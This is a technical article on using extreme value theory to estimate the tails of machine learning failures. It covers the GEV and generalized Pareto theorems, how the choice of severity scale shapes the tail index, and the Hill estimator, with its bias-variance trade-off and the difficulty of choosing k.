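# Estimating the tails of machine learning failures: Hill estimators, power-law fits and extreme value models

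## What a tail is and the two theorems that describe it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events larger than most or all of those on record. Hydrologists use it for floods, insurers for their largest claims, and engineers for the load at which a material breaks. *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, also applies it to heatwaves and to suspiciously fast running records. In machine learning, the events are failures, such as a forecast that misses by a wide margin, an input unlike anything in the training data, or a rare harmful reply from a language model.

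A developer tests a system on a thousand cases and then releases it to users who will bring it a million. The worst case in that million may matter more than all the others together, but the test set almost certainly contains nothing like it, because an event with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a thousand draws. Counting test errors can't estimate the probability of such a case, because the observed share of errors above a given size falls in steps of 1/1,000 and reaches zero just past the largest error in the test set, although larger errors may well be possible.

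A more flexible model does not close this gap either. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that neural networks make almost no assumptions about how their data arose. This helps between data points but leads to arbitrary behaviour beyond them. AI weather models, for instance, generalise less well than physical models to record-breaking weather. Any guarantee about a region without data needs an extra assumption. Extreme value theory uses a fairly mild one, that far enough out the distribution takes one of a few regular shapes, so moderately large failures give information about very large ones.

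### The basic terms

Severity is the size of a single failure on a stated scale, such as degrees of forecast error or dollars lost. How often failures happen is a separate matter. Write X for the severity of a randomly drawn failure and F(x) for the probability that X is at most x. The survival function is the probability that X exceeds x:

S(x) = 1 − F(x)

The tail is the part of S(x) at large x. To study it, an analyst picks a threshold u and keeps only the observations above it, which are called exceedances. The amount by which an observation exceeds the threshold, X − u, is its excess. If k of the n observations are exceedances, the effective sample size for estimating the tail is k, which is usually far smaller than n.

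A few large values can make up most of a total. Smith and Weissman describe 15 years of insurance claims by a multinational oil company, 393 after grouping. The largest claim made up 26% of the total cost and the ten largest made up 55%, so an analyst who removed those ten as outliers would leave out more than half the cost.

In a power-law tail the survival function falls like a power of x:

S(x) ≈ C · x^(−α) for large x

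The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the severity halves the probability of exceeding it when α = 1 and divides that probability by eight when α = 3. The formal definition replaces the constant C with a slowly varying function, meaning that the ratio of its value at 2x to its value at x tends to 1 as x grows. Mathematicians call such tails regularly varying.

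### The theorem for block maxima

Let M be the largest of n independent severities drawn from the same distribution, with distribution function F. The chance that M is at most x is F(x)^n, because all n draws must be at most x. As n grows, this shows only that M approaches the largest possible value, which may be infinite. To get a more informative limit, we rescale M by subtracting a number b and dividing by a positive number a, both chosen to suit n.

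The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns what the rescaled maximum can look like. If its distribution settles down to any limit that is not a single fixed point, that limit belongs to the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

H(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ) }, wherever the square bracket is positive

Here μ sets the location, ψ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/ψ]}. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett stated the result in 1928 and Boris Gnedenko proved it rigorously in 1943.

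The family is small because of a consistency requirement. The maximum of a block of 10,000 draws is also the largest of ten maxima from blocks of 1,000. If both block sizes are close to the limit, the largest of ten draws from the limit distribution must have that same distribution, apart from a shift and a stretch. Only the GEV has this property for every number of blocks.

A pure power law, S(x) = x^(−α) for x above 1, illustrates the convergence. If we divide the maximum of n draws by n^(1/α), the chance that the result is at most x is (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n. As n grows, this tends to exp(−x^(−α)), which is a GEV distribution with ξ = 1/α.

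### The theorem for excesses over a threshold

The block maxima method wastes data because it keeps only the largest value in each block. Splitting a test set of a thousand cases into blocks of a hundred leaves ten maxima, and the second-worst case in one block may be worse than the maximum of another. From the 1970s, statisticians turned to modelling every observation above a high threshold instead.

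*Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* (de Haan, 1971) considers how much longer a light bulb will last after it has burned for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, the old bulb's remaining life has the same distribution as a new bulb's lifetime. For other lifetime distributions, the distribution of remaining life changes with t, and the problem is to find the shapes it can approach as t becomes large.

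By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, as the threshold u rises towards the largest possible value, the excess over u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0, wherever the bracket is positive

The scale σ depends on the threshold. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−y/σ), the same exponential form as in the light bulb example. The approximation is exact for the pure power law, where the chance of exceeding u + y, given that u is exceeded, is (1 + y/u)^(−α). This is a GPD with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α.

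James Pickands proved that this limit exists exactly when the limit for block maxima does, and that ξ is the same in both. Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan established the result for ξ of zero or more. In *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975), Pickands writes that the condition holds "for all common continuous distribution functions". Smith and Weissman show that it fails for S(x) = 1/log x, a tail so heavy that no rescaling produces a limit. They also note that counts, such as those from a Poisson distribution, are typically too lumpy to have a smooth limit.

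Multiplying the GPD by the share of the sample above the threshold gives an estimate for the whole distribution beyond u:

S(x) ≈ (k/n) · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

This allows extrapolation from a thousand cases to a million. Both parameters have to be estimated from the k exceedances, for example by maximum likelihood. For a power-law tail, ξ can also be estimated with the Hill estimator, which averages log ratios among the largest values.

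### What ξ means

The sign of ξ separates three kinds of tail.

When ξ is above 0, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, and the matching GEV type is the Fréchet distribution. Student's t distribution has such a tail, with α equal to its degrees of freedom.

When ξ is 0, the tail falls faster than any power of x, and maxima follow the Gumbel distribution. The normal and exponential distributions are the usual examples.

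When ξ is below 0, severity has a finite upper limit, at μ − ψ/ξ in the GEV and u − σ/ξ in the GPD. The matching GEV type is the reverse Weibull. For example, if a bus leaves every ten minutes and a passenger arrives at a random time, the wait is uniformly distributed and never exceeds ten minutes. The uniform distribution has ξ = −1, and *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) treats it as a special case of this class.

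Small differences in ξ can greatly change the estimated probability of an extreme error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test errors exceed the threshold u = 10 and the scale is σ = 5. For the probability of an error above 60, the formula gives one in 720 if ξ = 0.5, about one in 440,000 if ξ = 0, and zero if ξ = −0.25, because then no error can exceed 30.

The table compares known distributions by the levels that one draw in a thousand and one draw in a million exceed. "Pareto" is the pure power law starting at 1.

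| Distribution | ξ | One in 1,000 | One in 1,000,000 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal, log-scale standard deviation 1 | 0 | 22 | 116 | 1.65 | 4.67 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.33 | 10 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 100 | 10,000 | 3 | infinite |
| Pareto, α = 0.8 | 1.25 | 5,623 | 31.6 million | infinite | infinite |

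### Which averages exist

An entry is infinite when the moment it depends on is infinite. The moment of order m is the average of X raised to the power m, so the mean is the moment of order 1, and the variance needs the moment of order 2. For a power-law tail, large values contribute to the moment of order m in proportion to the integral of x^(m − 1 − α), so the moment is finite if m is less than α and infinite if m is greater than α. For a pure Pareto distribution, the moment of order α is also infinite.

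At α = 0.8 the mean is infinite. The average of a sample of n observations is still finite, but it tends to grow like n^(0.25) instead of settling, so ten thousand times as much data makes it about ten times larger. A report of "average harm per failure" would mostly reflect how long someone had been collecting data. Smith and Weissman note that an infinite mean (ξ above 1) is considered unrealistic in most, but not all, applied work.

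At α = 1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The sample average converges, but its typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as much data rather than four times. Textbook standard errors are invalid here because they assume a finite variance.

At α = 3 the mean and variance are finite, so the usual standard error for the mean is valid in large samples. The third moment, which measures skewness, is infinite for the pure Pareto. The variance is also hard to estimate because squared severities have a tail index of 1.5.

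### Heavy-tailed does not mean power law

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) and other work use the formal definition that the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ. Every power-law tail meets this definition. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) lists two other distributions that do: the lognormal, where the logarithm of X is normally distributed, and the Weibull with a shape parameter below 1.

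The lognormal causes the most confusion because it is heavy-tailed but has ξ = 0. Ignoring slowly changing factors, an exponential tail falls like exp(−λx), a power law like exp(−α log x) and a lognormal like exp(−c(log x)²). For large x, (log x)² is much smaller than x, so the lognormal has a heavier tail than any exponential. It is also much larger than log x, so the lognormal has a lighter tail than any power law, and all its moments are finite.

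We can also see this by measuring the exponent locally, as the slope of log S(x) against log x. A pure power law has the same slope everywhere. For the lognormal in the table, the slope is about 3.4 at the one-in-a-thousand level and 5.0 at the one-in-a-million level, and it keeps steepening without limit. One over this exponent, which corresponds to ξ, therefore goes to 0.

A power law may overtake a lognormal only far into the tail. At both levels in the table, the lognormal exceeds the Pareto with α = 3. The Pareto is larger at one in a billion, where it reaches about 1,000 and the lognormal about 400. A distribution with ξ = 0 can therefore still produce very large values. Engelke and colleagues label this case "light tails", a common shorthand that does not fit the lognormal.

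Power laws are also attractive regardless of the data, because their concise, tractable form makes them convenient for statistical inference (*Scale-free Networks Well Done*, 2018). That is a good reason to study them, but evidence for a heavy tail is not enough to establish a power law, and of the two, only a power law implies infinite moments.

### Two naming traps

The letter α has two meanings in this literature. Here it is the tail index, the exponent of the survival function. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, use it for the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by 1. They report that α typically lies between 2 and 3, which corresponds to a tail index between 1 and 2. A reader who mistakes an α of 2.5 from that paper for a tail index will conclude that the variance is finite, when the tail index is 1.5 and the variance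 is infinite. A published α of 1 or less for an unbounded tail must be a tail index, because a density with that exponent cannot have a total probability of 1. Notation for the shape parameter also varies. Engelke and colleagues write γ for ξ, and older work often uses k for −ξ.

The name "Weibull" can also mislead, because many authors use it for two different distributions. The engineer Waloddi Weibull studied the strength of materials, where a system may fail as soon as its weakest element does, so his distribution describes minima. It has a lower limit but no upper one, and the maxima of samples drawn from it follow the Gumbel type. The GEV type with ξ below 0 is its mirror image, which describes maxima and has an upper limit.

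Machine learning papers use both the ordinary and the reverse Weibull, since they work with distances and classifier scores. *Learning the Compositional Spaces for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2018) fits an ordinary Weibull to the lowest scores a classifier gives to members of a class and a reverse Weibull to the highest scores it gives to non-members. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, flip the sign of distances so that the smallest becomes the largest and the theorem for maxima applies. The negated distances cannot exceed zero, so the reverse Weibull applies. The correct version in any such paper depends on which end of the scale has the limit.

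### What the theorems assume

In their basic form, both theorems require independent draws from one unchanging distribution, but independence can be relaxed. Smith and Weissman show that, under a mild condition on long-range dependence, the maxima of dependent sequences can still have only GEV limits, though large values may arrive in clusters. If the average cluster has four members, the maximum of a thousand draws behaves roughly like the maximum of 250 independent ones. Near-duplicate test prompts could easily produce such clusters.

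The assumption that the distribution stays the same is harder to drop. Engelke and colleagues state that the extreme points they consider come from the same distribution as the training data and are merely rare. If the developer updates the model, or users start asking for different things, the new distribution's tail may differ from the old one's, and careful fitting cannot correct for the difference.

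The threshold must also be high enough for the GPD to be a good approximation, yet low enough to leave data above it to fit. There is no exact level above which the approximation starts to hold. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes the theory as providing "asymptotic models that are fitted to non-asymptotic data".

Convergence can be extremely slow. For maxima of normal data, the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand to a million. The true ξ is 0 for both the normal distribution and the lognormal in the table, but at finite sample sizes a GEV with a nonzero ξ fits their maxima better. By Smith and Weissman's formulas, the best approximation to the largest of a thousand normal draws has ξ of about −0.10, which implies an upper limit that the normal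 distribution does not have. For the lognormal, the best-fitting ξ is about 0.22 for a thousand draws and still 0.17 for a million, which an analyst could easily mistake for a power law with α between 4 and 6.

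## Choosing the severity scale, and how the choice decides the tail

Before estimating the tail index ξ, an analyst has to decide how to score the severity of each failure. The index describes the distribution of these scores rather than the model itself, so the same model making the same mistakes can have a finite upper limit on one scale and a power-law tail on another. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) call the behaviour of the failure tail a property of the model, but only "given a fixed task distribution and risk score", and a developer can change both.

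### One set of failures, three kinds of tail

Suppose a model answers a large collection of questions, and let p be the probability that it answers a given question correctly. The worst failures are the questions with p close to zero. Suppose also that the share of such questions follows a power law:

P(p < ε) ≈ C · ε^β for small ε

A small β means that the model has almost no chance of answering many of the questions correctly. Three common ways to turn p into a severity all rank the questions in the same order.

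The probability of error, 1 − p, cannot exceed 1. For a threshold u = 1 − δ just below that limit, a question's error probability exceeds u when p < δ, and exceeds u by more than y when p < δ − y. The probability of the second event divided by that of the first is (1 − y/δ)^β, which is the survival function of a GPD with ξ = −1/β and σ = δ/β.

The log loss, −log p, is the usual training loss for language models. It exceeds t when p < e^(−t), so its survival function is about C · e^(−βt). This is an exponential tail, with ξ = 0.

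The inverse probability, 1/p, is the average number of independent attempts the model needs to get the question right. It exceeds x when p < 1/x, so its survival function is about C · x^(−β). This is a power-law tail with α = β and ξ = 1/β.

The table works this out for C = 1 and β = 0.5.

| | 1 − p | −log p | 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Level that 1 question in 10 exceeds | 0.99 | 4.6 | 100 |
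| Level that 1 in 100 exceeds | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| Level that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | 0.999999 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 2 | infinite |

For the same questions, an analyst using the first column would correctly report that the worst case is known and almost reached, while one using the last column would correctly report that the average does not exist.

Real scores differ in the same way. Schwarzer and Niekum scored conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B for the scores that need a language model. From samples of 5,000 conversations, they forecast the largest score among 50,000, assuming an exponential tail. For reply length, a toxicity classifier's score and the log-probability of a harmful first word, the forecasts were too high in a way that suggests these scores have an upper limit. For the average log loss per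 token, the error was close to what an exponential tail would produce. When the log loss was totalled over the reply instead of averaged, the error changed direction and the forecasts were too low on average, though they varied widely.

### Evidence for the power law near zero

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from Pythia, an older family of small language models, with 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. Averaged over problems, this chance fell much more slowly, like k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when P(p < ε) falls like ε^b as ε approaches 0, so their b is β.

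They estimate β at values from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. At β = 0.37, ξ is about −2.7 for the error probability and about 2.7 for the inverse probability. They suggest that the pattern arises partly because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a spread of difficulty, in which case β depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

The evidence covers only values of p large enough for the sampling to resolve, here about one in 10,000 and above. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a fixed number of answers per task cannot determine β, however many tasks there are. Only more answers per task can reduce the ambiguity. For 64 answers per task, they construct two populations of tasks with identical distributions of the number of correct answers. In one, p is uniform between 0 and 1, so β = 1 and 1/p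 has a power-law tail. In the other, p takes only a finite number of values and the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially, so there is no power law.

Fitting a curve to the estimated probabilities adds an assumption and sometimes introduces an error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows an example where a binned fit of a Beta distribution to uniformly distributed probabilities puts too much weight near zero. This makes the tail of 1/p look heavier than it is.

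*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that when p follows a Beta distribution, its density near 0 governs the chance that k attempts all fail, and its density near 1 governs the chance that they all succeed. Both chances decrease as powers of k, generally with different exponents. The tail near 0 therefore matters to a developer who needs one correct proof out of many attempts, and the tail near 1 matters to a developer who needs an agent to act correctly every time.

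### What a change of scale does to a tail

Let Y = g(X), where g is an increasing function. Then Y exceeds g(x) exactly when X exceeds x, so if one failure in a thousand exceeds x on the first scale, one in a thousand exceeds g(x) on the second. Averages do not convert this way. In the table, the mean log loss is 2, which converts to e², or about 7.4, on the 1/p scale, but the mean of 1/p is infinite.

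Taking logs turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, because P(log X > t) = P(X > e^t) ≈ C · e^(−αt). Exponentiating does the reverse. A variable with survival function 1/log x has a tail too heavy for the extreme value theorems to apply, but its logarithm has survival function 1/t, a power law with α = 1.

Raising severity to a positive power c divides α by c and multiplies ξ by c, since P(X^c > y) = P(X > y^(1/c)) ≈ C · y^(−α/c). *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (Haxholli and Lorenzi, 2023) uses this rule for the losses of trained models. If absolute errors have α = 1.8, their mean is finite, but squared errors have α = 0.9 and an infinite mean. A team could then rank models by mean absolute error but not by mean squared error.

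The power rule applies only to power-law tails. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010) show in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* that a positive power leaves the limiting ξ unchanged when ξ is zero or negative. For example, (1 − p)² has the same ξ as 1 − p, because it is about 1 − 2p when p is near zero. A transformation that stretches the region next to the upper limit can still change ξ, as replacing 1 − p with 1/p does.

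In finite samples even this protection fails. Wadsworth and colleagues fitted a GEV to weekly maxima of winter wave heights in the North Sea and estimated ξ = −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to −0.06. Engineers also care about the drag force on a platform, which is proportional to the square of the wave height. For squared heights the estimate was 0.11, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.19. The first fit implies that wave height has an upper limit and the second implies that it does not, and both intervals exclude zero. The estimated height of the wave expected once in 100 years was 14.7 metres from the first fit and 16.3 metres from the second.

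Theory explains the gap. At a finite level, raising the data to the power c shifts the apparent ξ by roughly c − 1 times the ratio of the maxima's scale to their location. For the waves, Wadsworth and colleagues estimated this ratio at 0.23, and −0.12 + 0.23 = 0.11. The shift disappears only far out in the tail. They therefore estimate the power together with the other parameters, so that uncertainty about which scale to use widens the final interval. That seems more honest than picking one scale and reporting its interval, although very extreme data contain little information about the power.

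Clipping replaces every severity above a cap m with m, which imposes an upper limit whatever the original tail was. If a program raises every p below 10^(−7) to 10^(−7) before taking logs, no log loss can exceed about 16.1. Because the clipped values pile up at m, the maximum of a large sample almost certainly equals m, so strictly the clipped variable has no ξ. An analyst who knows the cap can treat values equal to m as "at least m" and fit the tail below m.

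Estimating p by sampling is a less obvious form of clipping. Singh and Singh examined 140 CodeContests programming problems, with 10,000 answers to each from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On 87 of the problems, no answer was correct, so the estimated p is zero and both log loss and 1/p are infinite. Adding half a success to each count avoids the infinities but gives all 87 problems the same 1/p of about 20,000, so a correction chosen for convenience sets the top of the scale.

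### When a bounded score can stand for unbounded harm

An analyst can still use a score with an upper limit to study the tail of unbounded harm, but must know how harm grows as the score approaches its limit. Suppose the score s cannot exceed 1, P(1 − s < ε) ≈ C · ε^β for small ε, and harm grows like (1 − s)^(−γ). Harm then has a power-law tail with α = β/γ. The analyst can estimate β from the scores alone, but not γ. If β = 2, harm has α = 2 when γ = 1, but α = 0.5 and an infinite mean when γ = 4.

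The score must also distinguish between failures near the limit of its scale. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the error probability 1 − p to exactly 1 once p falls below about 3 × 10^(−8), so a file of error probabilities records the worst cases as identical. Storing log losses instead preserves their differences. With enough precision, an analyst can convert freely between scales. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a double logarithm to map probabilities onto the whole number line.

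No transformation of the score helps when harm depends on something the score doesn't measure. A chatbot may be equally likely to give a wrong dose for a vitamin and for a heart drug, but the consequences differ. The tail of the harm therefore depends on what users ask about and what they do with the answer, so the analyst has to measure the harm itself.

If ten failures costing $1 million each are as bad as one costing $10 million, dollars are the right scale for totals and averages. An analyst may still fit the tail on a log scale, as long as any claim about the mean refers to the mean in dollars.

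### Ordinal ratings have no tail index

Many organisations grade severity from 1 to 5. This scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. The labels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would keep the same order and be just as valid.

Suppose 10% of failures are at level 2 or above, 1% at level 3 or above, 0.1% at level 4 or above and 0.01% at level 5. If the levels are labelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the chance of reaching a label x is 1/x, which looks like a power law with α = 1. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the same data give α = 3.3, and with labels that rise by a factor of 100, they give α = 0.5. The original labels, 1 to 5, put a hard upper limit at 5. The data cannot show which set of labels is right, so any α fitted to them comes from the choice of labels. This applies to any incident database that grades harm in levels.

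Because severity ratings are ordered, an analyst can use them to calculate the share of failures at level 4 or above and check whether that share has risen. The analyst can estimate the tail from them only if each level corresponds to a measured range, such as $1 million to $10 million. The tail is then fitted to the boundaries of those ranges, and the labels are ignored.

### Checks before fitting

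The analyst should first settle what counts as one observation. A single reply either shows a harmful behaviour or does not, so it has no magnitude whose tail could be fitted. Jones and colleagues instead study each query's probability of producing the behaviour, which varies continuously. Singh and Singh note that this probability changes with the length limit, the program that extracts answers and the scorer. The analyst should also specify whether the losses come from one trained model or from a training procedure applied to many training sets. Haxholli and Lorenzi distinguish the two, and the second distribution can have a much heavier tail.

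The next step is to reduce each group of duplicate or clustered observations to one. The wave data had eight readings a day, so one storm could produce many high readings. Wadsworth and colleagues kept only the highest reading in each cluster, starting a new cluster after six consecutive readings below the threshold. This left 562 observations from more than 24,000 readings. For language models, the equivalent is to group prompts by template, user or conversation and keep the worst case from each group.

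Mixed populations are harder to detect. In a mixture with at least one power-law component, the heaviest component determines ξ, however small its share, but a sample may not show this. Suppose half the failures follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 and half cluster tightly around 10,000. With 500 failures of each kind, there is a 73% chance that no Pareto failure exceeds 10,000, in which case the largest values all come from the cluster. Haxholli and Lorenzi recommend estimating ξ separately in each group and taking the largest estimate. Because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, they first average several estimates within each group.

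That works only for groups that appear in the sample. If one query in 10,000 belongs to a dangerous type, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 almost certainly contains some. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the test contains none, the forecast is too low by the difference between the worst dangerous query and the worst ordinary one. More careful fitting cannot fix this, so the analyst has to look for such queries deliberately.

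If failures change over time, the data need to be split by date and model version before pooling. When the share of failures above a fixed threshold changes from month to month, a single tail fitted to the whole period does not describe any individual month. Wadsworth and colleagues used only winter readings because storms differ by season.

Finally, small failures may go unrecorded. If recording is complete above some level, a threshold at or above that level keeps the missing failures from biasing the estimate of ξ. They still make n too small, which inflates the estimated share of failures in the tail. The problem is worse if the chance of recording keeps rising with severity. If it rises like x^ρ over the range of the data, the recorded failures have an apparent tail index of α − ρ. With α = 2.5 and ρ = 0.8, the apparent index is 1.7, and an analyst would wrongly report that the variance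 is infinite.

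## The Hill estimator and the choice of how much data to use

After choosing a severity scale and removing duplicates, an analyst can estimate the tail. In 1975, Bruce Hill proposed what is now the most popular estimator of ξ for power-law tails. It uses only the k largest observations and the next one below them, so it requires no assumptions about the shape of the rest of the distribution. The analyst has to choose k, and that choice often affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

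### From log excesses to a formula

Suppose the tail is an exact power law above a threshold u. Since taking logs turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, the log excess, log(X/u), has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is ξ. For exponential data, the maximum likelihood estimate of the mean is the sample average, so the natural estimate of ξ is the average log excess. Drees (2018), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, derives the estimator this way and then replaces the fixed u with the (k + 1)th largest observation. If X(1) is the largest value, X(2) the second largest and so on, the Hill estimate is

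ξ̂ = (1/k) · [log(X(1)/X(k+1)) + log(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + log(X(k)/X(k+1))]

The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the average of k log excesses has a standard error of ξ/√k. In practice the analyst uses ξ̂ in place of ξ.

### Five losses by hand

In this example, the five largest losses are 100, 50, 30, 20 and 15, and the next is 10. The left half of the table gives the Hill estimate for k = 5. The right half repeats the calculation after adding 10 to every loss.

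| Loss | Ratio to 10 | Log ratio | Loss plus 10 | Ratio to 20 | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.303 | 110 | 5.5 | 1.705 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.609 | 60 | 3 | 1.099 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.099 | 40 | 2 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.693 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| Average | | 1.222 | | | 0.825 |

For the original losses, ξ is about 1.22 and α about 0.82, which implies an infinite mean. The standard error is 1.22/√5, or about 0.55. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% range for ξ of 0.15 to 2.29, so α could be from about 0.4 to above 6. That range includes both tails with an infinite mean and tails with a finite sixth moment.

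The symmetric range is a poor approximation for such a small k. Jordanova and Stehlík (2015), in *Flexible Extreme Value Inference and Hill Plots*, show that for exact Pareto data the Hill estimate follows a gamma distribution with mean 1/α and variance 1/(kα²). This distribution is skewed when k is small. It gives a 95% interval for α of 0.27 to 1.68, which does not settle whether the mean is finite but excludes a finite variance. This narrower interval relies entirely on the assumption that the power law is exact from 10 upwards, which five numbers can hardly confirm. Under the gamma distribution, 1/ξ̂ also overestimates α on average, by a factor of k/(k − 1), or 25% here.

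Larger samples can leave the same kind of doubt. Drees analysed 1,959 large US health insurance claims and used the 125 largest non-hospital charges to estimate ξ at 0.495, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.58. The corresponding interval for α is 1.7 to 2.4, which is consistent with either a finite or an infinite variance.

### The estimate depends on where zero is

Adding 10 to every loss lowers the estimate of ξ to about 0.83 and raises α to about 1.2. The estimated tail now has a finite mean instead of an infinite one, although the gaps between the losses are unchanged. Multiplying every loss by a constant does not change the estimate, because the constant cancels in the ratios. Converting losses from dollars to euros therefore has no effect on the estimate, but subtracting a deductible from each loss does.

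The difference carries through to any forecast. The usual companion to the Hill estimate is Weissman's formula, which estimates the level that a loss exceeds with probability p as

X(k+1) · (k/(np))^ξ̂

Suppose the six losses are the largest of 100. For p = 0.001, the formula gives 10 × 50^1.22, or about 1,190. If the analyst adds 10 to every loss, applies the formula and subtracts 10 from the answer, the result is about 490.

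In theory, adding a constant to every value does not change the tail index, since x + 10 and x are nearly equal in relative terms when x is very large. But it does change how far into the tail the analyst must go before the ratios stabilize, and the effect on the estimate can be large. For example, the log of 40°C over 30°C is 0.29, while the log of the same two temperatures in kelvins is 0.03, so a Hill estimate for hot days would be about nine times larger in Celsius. Machine learning scores often have an equally arbitrary zero, for example when a team records only the part of an error that exceeds a tolerance.

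A natural zero does not guarantee a good fit either. When Drees plotted the Hill estimate for the hospital charges in the same claims, it climbed fairly steadily beyond k = 300, and two automatic procedures selected only the 38 and 26 largest charges, respectively. Adding $300,000 to every charge made the plot almost flat, and the same procedures then selected 143 and 134. Drees took the $300,000, which nothing about hospitals would suggest, from a generalized Pareto fit that gave a stable estimate of ξ with 1,400 or more of the charges.

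The GPD can fit a shifted tail because its scale σ is free, whereas the Hill estimator in effect sets σ = ξu. Estimating σ makes the estimate of ξ less precise. Its standard error under maximum likelihood is (1 + ξ)/√k, which is five times the Hill estimator's at ξ = 0.25 and twice at ξ = 1. But the analyst can often use many more observations with the GPD. For a shifted tail with ξ = 0.25 that is otherwise close to a power law, Drees's conditions allow k to grow almost as fast as n^(1/3) with the Hill estimator and n^(2/3) with the GPD. Ignoring constants, that is about 13 observations for the Hill estimator and 159 for the GPD in a sample of 2,000.

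### Bias and variance

Because real tails approach a power law only gradually, a larger k reduces random error but brings in observations from a region where the power law fits badly. Belzile and Davison state the standard result for large samples, in which k grows while k/n shrinks to zero:

√k · (ξ̂ − ξ) → normal distribution with mean λ/(1 − ρ) and variance ξ²

The mean is the bias term. It comes from a function A(t), which measures how far the tail is from its limiting power law around the level that one observation in t exceeds. The parameter ρ, which is zero or negative, describes how fast A(t) shrinks, and λ is the limit of √k · A(n/k). So for a particular sample, the Hill estimate has a systematic error of about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ) and a random error of about ξ/√k.

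The table illustrates this trade-off for 1,000 draws from the Fréchet distribution, for which ρ = −1. It gives both errors as percentages of the true ξ.

| k | Bias | Standard error | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5% | 22% | 22% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 14% | 14% |
| 200 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 9% |
| 800 | 42% | 3.5% | 42% |

The usual confidence interval includes only the standard error, so it narrows as the number of exceedances grows, whether or not the estimate improves. At k = 800 it would be narrow and centred on a value 42% too high, so it would almost certainly miss the true value.

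For this distribution, the best k is about 2n^(2/3), which is 200 of a thousand draws (20%) and 20,000 of a million (2%). Because the best share shrinks as the sample grows, a fixed rule such as "use the top 10%" is wrong in principle, as Belzile and Davison point out. Its bias never disappears, however large the sample.

Formulas for the best k depend on A and ρ, which an analyst must estimate from real data. Belzile and Davison describe estimates of ρ as typically far too noisy to be useful.

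### Hill plots and false plateaus

The traditional way to choose k is to plot the estimate for every k and look for a flat stretch. The line jumps about on the left because k is small, and usually drifts steadily on the right as the bias grows. If there is a plateau in between, the analyst takes its height as the estimate.

Belzile and Davison call choosing k "notoriously difficult". The estimates for k = 100 and k = 101 share almost all their data, so the plotted line wanders like a random walk and can have flat stretches by chance. Agreement across a range of k is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples. Plotting against log k helps somewhat, because it gives more room to the small values of k, where the bias is lowest.

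For some distributions, the Hill plot has no plateau. Jordanova and Stehlík discuss one known as the "Hill horror" distribution, in which one draw in t exceeds the level t^ξ · log t. The logarithm changes so slowly that it looks like part of the power. With a true ξ of 0.5, the Hill estimate centres on about 0.68 for the top 1% of the distribution, 0.63 for the top 0.1% and still 0.57 for the top millionth. An analyst using the top 1% would report α of about 1.5 and an infinite variance, when the true α is 2.

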